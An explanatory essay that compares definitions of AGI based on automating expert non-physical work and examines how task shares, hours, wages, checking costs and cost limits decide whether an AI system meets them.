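# AI that could automate most expert non-physical work: what the claim means and how it is tested

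## The claim and the definitions it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could match or exceed people at nearly all mental work, unlike systems that play chess or recognise faces and do little else. Researchers, companies and governments use the term in several incompatible senses. Under one common economic definition, whether an AI counts as AGI depends on the share of human work it can do, not on its internal workings or its scores on cognitive tests.

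In its short briefing *AGI*, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, defines AGI as a system that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". That work has to include "complex, months-long projects". The briefing, which has references up to May 2025, presents this as a working definition and notes that others differ. METR says such a system could take over tasks in software, law, finance, clinical diagnosis, drug discovery, marketing and engineering. It treats robots that do physical work as something AGI might lead to later.

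Five parts of the wording need a meaning before anyone can check a system against it:

- *Automate.* A machine might draft work that a person then corrects, or it might deliver finished work that nobody looks over. The word also leaves open whether the system merely could do the work or already does it for somebody.
- *Vast majority.* This could be a share of tasks, of occupations, of hours or of wages, and a system might pass on one count and fail on another.
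- *Non-physical.* Many jobs mix the two kinds of work. A nurse writes up notes and also lifts patients.
- *Expert level.* The person on the other side of the comparison could be the median worker in a trade, someone near the top of it, or the best alive.
- *Months-long.* A project of six months is more than a pile of short tasks. Early decisions bind later ones, the client changes the brief, and somebody has to remember why things stand as they do.

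### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model, the core of a modern AI system, is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a written answer. Training determines the function's numerical settings. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in a passage of text. A model on its own stops after it answers. An agent is a model that works in steps with tools such as a browser, a file system or a program that runs code, using the result of each action to choose the next.

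A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, connects it to tools, returns their results and often keeps notes for it. A model can do far better in a good harness than in a poor one, so a claim about what "an AI" can do is nearly always about a model and a harness together.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that evaluators use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark could consist of 200 contracts in which a lawyer has planted errors, with one point for each error found. A high score would show that a system is good at finding planted errors, but not whether it could handle a real client's contract, where nobody knows in advance how many errors there are.

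### Where the economic wording comes from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back to *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud feared that automated arms production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. He described AI that would rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. He argued that people limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes and refuse orders, and that a general replacement for the human brain would lift that limit.

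The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI by economic value rather than military use, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It drops the earlier comparison with the brain and adds a requirement of autonomy. "Most" is weaker than METR's "vast majority", and the definition does not specify which humans. It does not exclude physical work either, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and infer that the company did not mean to include physical work.

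OpenAI has also promised that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition for doing so. Nobody can tell whether that condition has been met without knowing what counts as success. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which refers to AGI that benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

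Surveys of AI researchers use a similar test called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A questionnaire reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) defined it as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), with 352 replies from researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, set a much higher bar, under which HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept that sentence but also told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The second instruction makes clear that HLMI concerns what machines could do, whereas METR's definition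 leaves unclear whether "automates" means that machines could do the work or that they are actually doing it.

HLMI in this sense is stricter than METR's AGI because it includes physical tasks, allows only the jury-like exceptions and takes cost into account. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* has since used HLMI for AIs that are better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and reports a median forecast of 2030 from its participants. The 2024 paper gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The two dates refer to different events and come from different groups of forecasters.

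Common definitions of AGI dropped physical work for a practical reason. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that robots kept failing at tasks like folding laundry, and that the definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. METR's restriction to "non-physical" work comes from that narrowing.

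### Definitions that measure something else

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests for this by measuring a profile of abilities, as psychologists have long done with people. The profile covers ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. They are taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% is AGI.

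Hendrycks and colleagues test AI with tasks similar to those psychologists give people. In one test of long-term memory, the AI meets several fictional characters and has to recall their hobbies after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that their score does not directly predict automation, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of a person's job.

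François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, as Aguilera Briones (2026) summarises his view in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. He therefore rejects performance as the thing to measure. By his definition, a system that learns a task from a few examples is more intelligent than one that performs it perfectly after a million practice runs. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks therefore use puzzles that people solve easily without special training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, expresses the same intuition in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, saying that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet.

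Other definitions use economic outcomes. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has set the benchmark at 10% economic growth. These definitions sound close to METR's but differ from it because profit and growth depend on prices, customers, the law and rivals, as well as on what the system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

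### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a laboratory has finished a system but not yet released it. Its harness saves everything the model learns to files and reads them back when needed. With these files, the system matches good professionals in law, accounting, programming and most other desk occupations, including on projects that last six months. Without them, it retains nothing between sessions. Its skill comes from an immense record of human work, and on a puzzle unlike anything in that record, it needs hundreds of examples where a person needs three.

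This system is AGI by METR's definition, provided that "automates" means "could automate". It is not AGI by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who test long-term memory in a fresh session with external tools switched off. The system would score zero on that ability, so its total score could be at most 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case and call the condition a form of "amnesia". They also doubt that such a system could exist, because they think long inputs cannot replace real memory once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Long projects are the way to test that claim, since they show how far a harness can make up for a gap in a model.

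Chollet's standard would also exclude the system because it is slow with new puzzles. The outcome definitions would exclude it too, since an unreleased product earns no profit and doesn't affect growth rates. Two years after release, the same model might meet both outcome definitions. Conversely, an AI with the full score of a well-educated adult would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it might know no more tax law than most well-educated adults and so fall short of METR's expert level.

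Aguilera Briones ran a comparable exercise on a claim people actually make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on ability profiles or skill learning. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that the systems replace labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement but doesn't measure its extent. It helps explain why the September 2026 claims about OpenAI's model Astra settled so little.

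### Why forecasters and policy makers prefer the economic version

A forecaster needs an event that people can later agree has happened. Such an event is easier to define by work than by intelligence, because people can check whether a task was done, employers already judge its quality, and nobody has to settle a theory of the mind first. Morris and colleagues, who criticise the charter's wording on other grounds, grant that economic value could serve as a yardstick. The same test would also apply to a machine built on principles nobody has thought of yet.

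Defining AI by the work it can do appeals to policy makers because many of the consequences they worry about follow from the work itself. If machines can do most desk jobs, questions about employment and wages arise whether or not the machines understand anything. METR adds the security concern that systems running major corporate, military or governmental functions would have access to power and resources they could misuse. Regulators also need a test they can apply to decide when a rule takes effect. Pei Wang, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, thinks it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI.

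The economic version is still sensitive to phrasing. The survey that gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 also included a question about when all human labour could be automated, and Aguilera Briones notes that the even-odds date for that was 2116, 69 years later. The two questions are nearly the same, since occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation.

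The main objection in principle is that economic value is not a property of a mind. It depends on who wants the work, how many others can do it and what the law allows, so a machine could cross the threshold because wages had changed, even if its abilities had not. Morris and colleagues add that some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They also read the charter's wording as implying that a system must be deployed, since an unused system produces no value.

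In 1997, Gubrud wrote that his systems did not have to be conscious or to possess "any other competence that is not strictly relevant to their application"; they only had to be able to replace human brains in tasks. Morris and colleagues add that any definition of AGI should judge a system by what it can do, whatever process lies behind it, and by its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. On that reading, economic value only helps to choose the tasks, and the test measures the system's ability to perform them.

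I find no way for the defender to keep the word "intelligence" in its full sense after this reply.

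## Which work counts, and how much of it

Choosing tasks by economic value requires deciding which work to include. METR limits the tasks to "non-physical" work, a term people often use as though it meant "remote" or "done on a computer". The three categories overlap, but a system could do all computer work and still be unable to do a good deal of non-physical work.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of what people do with a chatbot, counts a task as physical if it requires touching or moving objects or people. Typing and using a mouse do not count. The research institute Epoch AI defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. The newsletter One Useful Thing uses a narrower category, computer work, and takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most experts at most "intellectual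 tasks you can do with a computer". Its author concedes that this leaves out dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### Hard cases

A surgeon who diagnoses from scans and blood tests is doing non-physical work and could do it from home. If she has to press on the patient's abdomen to find where it hurts, only the pressing is physical, but an AI couldn't do the reasoning until someone supplied the findings. Similarly, a site engineer types a report at a desk, so it passes all three tests, but the report depends on walking round the site and looking at a crack in a beam. Classing the report as non-physical assumes that someone else will inspect the site.

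Negotiation is non-physical work, but it can be done remotely only if the other side agrees to a video call, and a deal made over dinner does not involve a computer. Managers who spend most of the week in meetings are in a similar position. Tomlinson and colleagues give the planning and directing done by chief executives as an example of non-physical work, yet a filter for computer work could easily exclude it.

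Whether teaching counts as non-physical work depends on the age of the pupils. Explaining fractions to a fifteen-year-old involves no physical contact and works tolerably over a screen, but keeping twenty-five small children in a room and helping one of them with a coat have to be done in person.

### How O\*NET splits jobs into tasks

Nearly all the research starts from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes about 1,000 occupations through 18,796 short task statements. As Tomlinson and colleagues explain, each task belongs to one occupation but also maps to broader activities that many occupations share. O\*NET groups about 2,000 of these detailed activities into 332 broader ones, and those into 41. Surveys ask workers in an occupation whether they do a task and, if so, how often, on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Workers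 also rate each task's importance. The surveys do not cover how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) have to make an assumption about this in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*.

Researchers now mostly use language models to sort the tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues had GPT-5 apply the touching-or-moving test to all 18,796 tasks, and two people labelled a random 200 by hand. One person agreed with the model on 183 of the 200 and the other on 184, while the two people agreed with each other on 181, so the model was about as reliable as a second person.

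Sorting for computer work gives much less stable results. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept tasks that GPT-4o judged possible to finish on a computer, in occupations it judged to be mainly computer work, and dropped tasks that workers do monthly or less often. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), by another team, used the same two computer criteria, noted that the model sometimes excluded nurses and teachers, and ended with 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. The frequency rule explains some of the gap, but one set is nearly five times the size of the other, so "AI can do most computer tasks" would be a different claim for each.

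A yes-or-no label also can't show that a task is partly physical. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which workers judged AI output on O\*NET tasks, used a model to estimate what percentage of the full task each written exercise covered, taking account of the task's physical, sensory and interpersonal parts. With this method, the site engineer's report might count as, say, 40% of a task.

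Tests of AI systems involve the same choices. To build GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked 44 occupations with a substantial amount of digital work. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that a language model decided which tasks were physical and which were digital.

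### Estimates of the share

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) provides the usual starting figure. Dingel and Neiman drew up 15 conditions from O\*NET surveys and ruled out any occupation that met at least one. For example, they excluded occupations where the average worker uses email less than once a month or spends most of the time walking, or where handling objects is very important. By this method, people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay more than average, so they account for 46% of wages, assuming equal hours across occupations.

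The paper describes 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that can be done from home, because it excludes only occupations with conditions that clearly rule this out. As an estimate of what software could do, 37% is too low in some respects and too high in others. Occupations with 8.6% of employment are excluded only because they involve working directly with the public, and much of that work could be done by phone or chat. Including them would raise the estimate to about 46% of jobs and 52% of wages. But the method also classes 98% of American teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying them would lower the estimate to about 31% of jobs. It classes childcare workers as able to work from home and travel agents as unable to, while the two authors' manual classification does the reverse.

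Epoch AI later had GPT-4o classify O\*NET tasks one at a time, with a spot check by the analyst, and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. That is close to Dingel and Neiman's figure, but theirs is a share of whole jobs. The five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three are all remote in 18%. Many remote tasks therefore belong to jobs that also require someone on site. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic had lowered people's standards for doing a job adequately from home, which would help explain why Dingel and Neiman's share is so much higher than 13% or 18%.

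All these figures concern what people could do remotely. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what employers offer, using nearly 600 million job advertisements from five English-speaking countries to track the share that allow at least one remote day a week. A job with one remote day includes some tasks that can be done remotely, but that doesn't show that software could do the whole job.

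### Most of what?

"Most" needs a denominator, and the four in common use give different tests.

| Counted | "Most" means | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than half of the task statements | A yearly task weighs as much as an hourly one |
| Hours | Tasks that fill more than half of working time | Public data do not record time by task, so researchers have to estimate it |
| Wages | Work that earns more than half of all pay | A pay rise for lawyers moves the result although no machine has changed |
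| Occupations | More than half of the job titles | The US list has several kinds of cook but one entry for maids and housekeepers |

Counting work in hours instead of tasks can change the conclusion about whether AI could do most of it. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimate the hours a task takes in a day by multiplying its frequency by the time one instance takes. They take frequency from O\*NET. To estimate the time, they had a language model say which task takes longer in every pair of tasks in an occupation, then solved for durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day. They also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank the same tasks. The model's rankings agreed moderately well with the workers' rankings, about as well as individual workers agreed with their colleagues' consensus.

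They applied these weights to "exposed" tasks, meaning tasks that AI could speed up a good deal. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed but only 16% of working time, because treatment notes are quick and massages are long. For actuaries, 37% of tasks are exposed but 89% of working time. Of the 25 most exposed occupations by task count, 11 drop off the list under the new weights, and nine of those are clerical or customer-service jobs.

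Weighting tasks by wages also changes the total. Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks exposed to AI-powered software account for 42% of US employment and 52% of the wage bill, so the same tasks make up most of the total by wages but not by employment. Their weights assume that every instance of every task in an occupation takes equally long, which probably understates slow, infrequent work.

Claims that combine two thresholds are even less reliable. One example is the share of workers who have at least half of their tasks covered by AI use. In 2024 data, Tomlinson and colleagues found that this share was near 0% if an activity had to make up 1% of chats to count as covered, and near 100% if it had to make up only 0.01%. They conclude that such data can be used to rank occupations but not to support claims about what share of the workforce is covered.

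Limiting a definition to non-physical work also changes whether a system could meet it. Published estimates all put remote work at less than half of tasks, jobs or wages. A system that did all remote work and nothing else would therefore not be doing "most economically valuable work" in the sense of OpenAI's charter, if the charter includes physical labour. If a definition covers only non-physical work, software could in principle do all of it, so a system could meet a threshold of the "vast majority".

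### One definition, clause by clause

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists and of forecasters with strong records, defines the threshold more exactly. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The definition also limits the system's running cost.

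"Commercially available" excludes any system a laboratory keeps to itself, so under this definition a company could delay AGI by holding back a finished system. The wording also leaves open whether selling to a dozen vetted customers is enough.

If a definition covers "every primarily non-physical occupation", a system that fails in even one of those occupations doesn't meet it. The definition doesn't specify whether "primarily" refers to tasks or hours, so an occupation in which desk work makes up most of the tasks but a third of the hours could be included or excluded. Excluding a mainly physical occupation also excludes all its paperwork, so a system could meet the definition without being able to write a nurse's notes.

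The 90% is a share of tasks, not hours. Bouquet and Sheffi put the median occupation at 19 tasks. If all of them are non-physical, a system can fail at only one, since 18 out of 19 is 95% and 17 is just under 90%. The top three tasks in an occupation take up about 31% of its labour on average, so the one failed task could be a tenth of the job. It could also be the task that all the others depend on. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that the tasks left to people may be the bottlenecks that set the quality of the whole service, and that they can become more valuable as the rest gets cheaper. The claim does not specify who decides which tasks are "economically useful".

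In a footnote to the same post, the Institute describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition sets a higher standard of skill but does not require success in every occupation.

### Why the standard stays at 2025

The standard for human performance needs a fixed year because it would otherwise rise as AI improved. By 2030 a good accountant will presumably use whatever AI is on sale, and can hand in its output unchanged when it is better than her own. A system might then never outperform her, however capable it became, because she could use the same system. Comparing systems with professionals as they worked in 2025 avoids this problem, though that standard still includes some AI use because many professionals were already using chatbots.

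The harder problem is that the tasks within a job change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that American work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, mostly within occupations, while job titles stayed much the same. Brand and Burnham expect AI to cause a similar shift, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. The Institute's wording fixes performance at its 2025 level but leaves unclear whether the list of tasks is fixed too.

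If the list of tasks is fixed in 2025, a system could pass by doing everything a paralegal did that year, even if paralegals in 2032 spend their days on supervision that isn't on the list. Updating the list would add tasks for which there is no 2025 performance to compare with. A fixed list can at least be checked, provided that someone saves a copy, since O\*NET changes several times a year. Nobody in 2032 can hire a professional from 2025, so the evidence would have to be work samples and timings collected in 2025.

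### Ten occupations and an uneven AI

Suppose an economy has ten occupations, each with the same number of workers, a 40-hour week and 20 non-physical tasks. An AI does some of the tasks better than the professionals they require and fails at the others.

| Occupation | Tasks done, of 20 | Hours those tasks take, of 40 | At least 90% of tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Tax preparer | 20 | 40 | Yes |
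| Translator | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Paralegal | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Technical writer | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Market analyst | 19 | 38 | Yes |
| Project manager | 18 | 16 | Yes |
| Contract negotiator | 16 | 20 | No |
| Animator | 14 | 22 | No |
| Mediator | 13 | 16 | No |

The AI does 180 of the 200 tasks, or 90%, which most people would call the vast majority. It covers 312 of the 400 hours, or 78%. If the first six occupations pay 30 dollars an hour and the other four pay 50, it covers 71% of wages. It reaches 90% in seven of the ten occupations.

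Under the Forecasting Research Institute's main definition, the AI is not AGI because it falls short in three occupations, and further progress in bookkeeping would not change that. Under the wording in the footnote, it would meet the condition on the share of tasks. In the project manager's row, the AI passes while doing less than half of the week's work, because three days of meetings make up only two entries on the task list.

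Real systems are uneven too. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, the best systems matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on GDPval, which is mostly research and writing. They did so in only 4% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that are mostly design, video and other multimedia work. Those projects took people about 29 hours on average, compared with 7 for GDPval tasks, so the gap reflects the length of the work as well as the kind.

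The unevenness of newer models is harder to find on a task list. One Useful Thing tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a series of open-ended jobs and called the result "Jagged AGI". The model wrote an original research paper with a clever design, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. It also made a course website that was accurate but joyless until the writer complained. These are one person's trials, but they show faults in taste and judgement, and O\*NET has no entry for either. Such faults affect many tasks at once, so a system could fail almost none of those tasks or nearly all of them, depending on how strict the judges are.

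## What it takes to automate work

The AI in the ten-occupation example does all 20 of a tax preparer's tasks better than the preparer does, but it may still not have automated tax preparation. Somebody may have to check every return, the system may cost more to run than the preparer earns, or firms may decline to use it.

### Four meanings of "automate"

A tax firm could use AI in any of these ways:

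- *Assistance.* The preparer asks the AI about a rule and fills in the return herself.
- *Checked work.* The AI fills in the whole return, and the preparer reads it, corrects it and signs it.
- *Unaided work.* The client uploads some documents, the AI files the return, and nobody at the firm reads it.
- *Replacement.* The firm gives the returns to the AI and no longer pays anyone to prepare them.

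Whether AI can assist with a job, do it with checking or do it unaided depends on the system's abilities, but whether it replaces workers depends on what the firm decides. A firm might cut half its tax preparers because the other half can quickly check returns drafted by AI, even though nobody would trust the AI alone. Another might keep all its preparers for years after the AI could work unaided, because the law requires a human signature. Feasible automation is the work that AI could do to the required standard, and actual automation is the work that people use it to do.

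| Definition | Degree of automation | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, in surveys of AI researchers | Unaided work; feasible is enough | Cheaper than human workers |
| OpenAI's charter | Unaided work ("highly autonomous"); some readers add deployment | None |
| METR | Feasible automation; does not specify whether a person may check | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Feasible automation by a product on sale; does not specify whether a person may check | Five times the cost of human labour |
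| OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit threshold | Any, including assistance | None, but the product has to sell at a profit |

The surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the strictest. "Unaided" excludes a system whose work a person has to correct, and "more cheaply" excludes one that costs more than the worker.

METR's definition of AGI makes more sense as a claim about feasible automation than about actual replacement, although "automates" on its own could mean replacement. METR also writes that AGI may or may not depress wages, depending partly on adoption rates and regulatory barriers. Adoption would not be an open question if AGI had, by definition, already replaced the workers. The profit threshold does not require replacing anyone, since a company could reach it by selling assistance to a very large number of people who all keep their jobs.

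Economists who model AGI also allow that some work AI could do may never be automated. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as the ability of AI to perform all tasks that humans can perform, but add that society may choose to keep people in some roles, such as priests and judges. In the model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), computers could do all economically valuable work, but the economy uses them first for "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, and may leave some "supplementary" work to people for good. Fortune (2026) quotes him suggesting that a large part of what people do now "may never be automated", because growth does not depend on it. If he is right, a definition that required AI to replace workers might never be met, even after AI could do every job.

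### Why a definition needs a limit on cost

Suppose a laboratory can produce an excellent legal opinion by running thousands of copies of a model for a day and choosing the best result. This costs 200,000 dollars, and a good law firm would charge 5,000. Under a definition with no cost limit, the system counts as doing a lawyer's work at expert level, although almost no client would buy the opinion at that price. That correctly describes the system's ability, which could matter for security, since a government might pay 40 times the usual price for some kinds of work. But we couldn't predict from this what will happen to lawyers.

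The Forecasting Research Institute caps inference cost, the cost of running the model, at five times the cost of equivalent human labour. This cap excludes the legal system above but admits systems that few employers would use. A firm that pays 100 dollars for a job has little reason to pay 500 for the same job done somewhat better, unless it needs the result overnight or can't find a professional. If running costs halved every year, a system exactly at the limit would take a little over two years to match the human price. Unlike the surveys' HLMI, the Institute's AGI could arrive well before anyone had a financial reason to replace people with it.

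The limit also leaves out what an employer pays to check the system's work and deal with its failures. These costs can exceed the cost of running the model.

### When delegating pays

In standard economic models of automation, a firm compares the cost of using a machine with the cost of using a worker. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), firms use a machine for a task when it produces a unit of output at least as cheaply as a worker would. This rule works when the machine's output is as good as the worker's. AI systems sometimes fail, and someone has to detect the failures, so a useful rule has to include the cost of both the failures and the checking.

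Let *h* be the cost of having a person do the task, *c* the cost of running the AI, *v* the cost of checking its output and *p* the probability that the output is good enough. Without AI, the firm pays h. With AI, it always pays c + v, and with probability 1 − p it rejects the result and pays a person h to do the task from the beginning. The expected cost is c + v + (1 − p) × h. This is less than h when

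c + v < p × h.

The table applies the rule to a task that costs 100 dollars when a person does it.

| Case | AI cost *c* | Checking *v* | Success *p* | c + v | p × h | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 5 | 10 | 80% | 15 | 80 | 35 | Yes |
| Slow check | 5 | 80 | 80% | 85 | 80 | 105 | No |
| Slow check, free AI | 0 | 80 | 80% | 80 | 80 | 100 | Breaks even |
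| Slow check, better AI | 5 | 80 | 95% | 85 | 95 | 90 | Yes |
| Quick check, poor AI | 5 | 10 | 30% | 15 | 30 | 85 | Yes |
| Perfect AI at five times the human cost | 500 | 0 | 100% | 500 | 100 | 500 | No |

If checking takes $10 worth of time, even an AI that succeeds only 30% of the time saves money. If checking takes $80 worth of time, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time loses money, and the firm would only break even if the AI were free. Cheaper AI therefore makes little difference for tasks that are slow to check.

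The rule stays the same if the firm runs the AI again after a failure instead of calling in a person. The expected number of attempts is 1/p, so the expected cost is (c + v)/p, which is below h when c + v < p × h. With a quick check, retrying lowers the expected cost from 35 dollars to about 19. The calculation assumes each attempt has the same chance of success, but an AI that misunderstood the task the first time may well misunderstand it again.

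A firm can also save v by not checking at all. Its expected cost is then c + (1 − p) × D, where D is the damage an undetected failure does. With the better AI in the table and damage of 1,000 dollars, the expected cost is 55 dollars without the check and 90 with it. If the damage is 10,000 dollars, the expected cost without the check is 505 dollars. But if the firm bears only a tenth of that damage and its customers bear the rest, its own expected cost is only 55 dollars, so it saves money by not checking.

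Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm gains no productivity by switching to a machine at break-even, when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, at least 57% of US private-sector productivity growth since then would not have happened, or 87% under their preferred assumptions. The estimates rely on ChatGPT to judge which tasks were automated in each decade, and the paper is marked as preliminary.

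### The work that remains

Most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks it can't, and the remaining tasks limit the gain. Suppose a worker needs one hour to finish a unit of work, and AI takes over a share *s* of that hour without needing any of her time. If the rest of the work is unchanged, each unit takes her 1 − *s* hours, so she finishes 1/(1 − *s*) units an hour. Automating half of her time doubles her output, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. These gains are upper limits, because they assume that customers want the extra output and that she can spend all the freed time on the remaining tasks.

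The share of work automated has to be measured in time. The project manager in the ten-occupation example could hand over 18 of her 20 tasks, or 90%, but those tasks filled only 16 of her 40 hours. Her output could therefore rise by a factor of 1.7 at most, not the factor of 10 that the 90% figure would imply.

Checking the AI's work greatly lowers the limit. If checking takes a tenth of the time the worker used to spend doing that work, each unit takes (1 − s) + 0.1 × s hours.

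| Share of time automated | Highest gain without checking | Highest gain if checking takes a tenth of the old time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | No limit | 10 times |

If the AI's work isn't checked, raising the share of work it does from 90% to 99% matters far more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Checking limits the gain to tenfold, however much of the work the AI does.

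### Weak links in the whole economy

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the same reasoning to economic growth. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but people aren't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones calls the tasks people still do "weak links" and expects them to delay large gains until machines do the vast majority of them.

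Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. Let *s* be the share of the economy's spending that goes on certain tasks, and suppose machines suddenly do those tasks with infinite productivity. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 1 or more, the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, so that a shortage of any task holds back everything else.

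They estimate that software makes up 2% of the US economy, so automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less at their own, lower value of σ. They put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, and the formula then gives a gain of 19% at σ = 0.3 (the paper prints 18%), 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75. The result therefore depends more on σ than on almost anything else in the calculation.

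The formula matches 1/(1 − s) when σ is 0.5, but it describes a different situation. The worker in the earlier calculation moves her freed time into the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of those tasks fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work don't move into other work. If they did, the gain would be larger. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, automating all cognitive work perfectly, which is more than METR's definition requires, would produce a one-off gain of 19%. That is less than two years of growth at the 10% rate Nadella set as his benchmark.

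Growth could continue if machines also sped up research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if automation continues at its historical pace, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income marks the point where the model breaks down and is not a forecast. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog, concludes in a discussion of Jones's essay that the effect on growth will probably be modest for a decade or two.

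Korinek and Suh add a limit that 1/(1 − s) leaves out. That formula grows without bound as s approaches 100% because it treats the machine's work as free. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines are capital, which is limited and is measured by the amount of work it could do in place of people. If the economy has as much capital as labour, full automation only doubles output. If it has ten times as much, output grows elevenfold. With capital fixed, output stops rising once half of all tasks are automated in the first case and ten-elevenths in the second, because no spare machines are left to take on more work. An AI that learned to do the remaining tasks would add nothing to output until people had built more machines.

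### When the remaining tasks change

The 1/(1 − s) limit assumes that the remaining work still has to be done, and in the same way. A manager's weekly meeting may exist only so that six analysts know what the others are doing. If one system does the work of all six, the meeting can disappear even though no AI has learned to run meetings. That part of the job then takes the manager no time, although the share of time automated never reached 100%.

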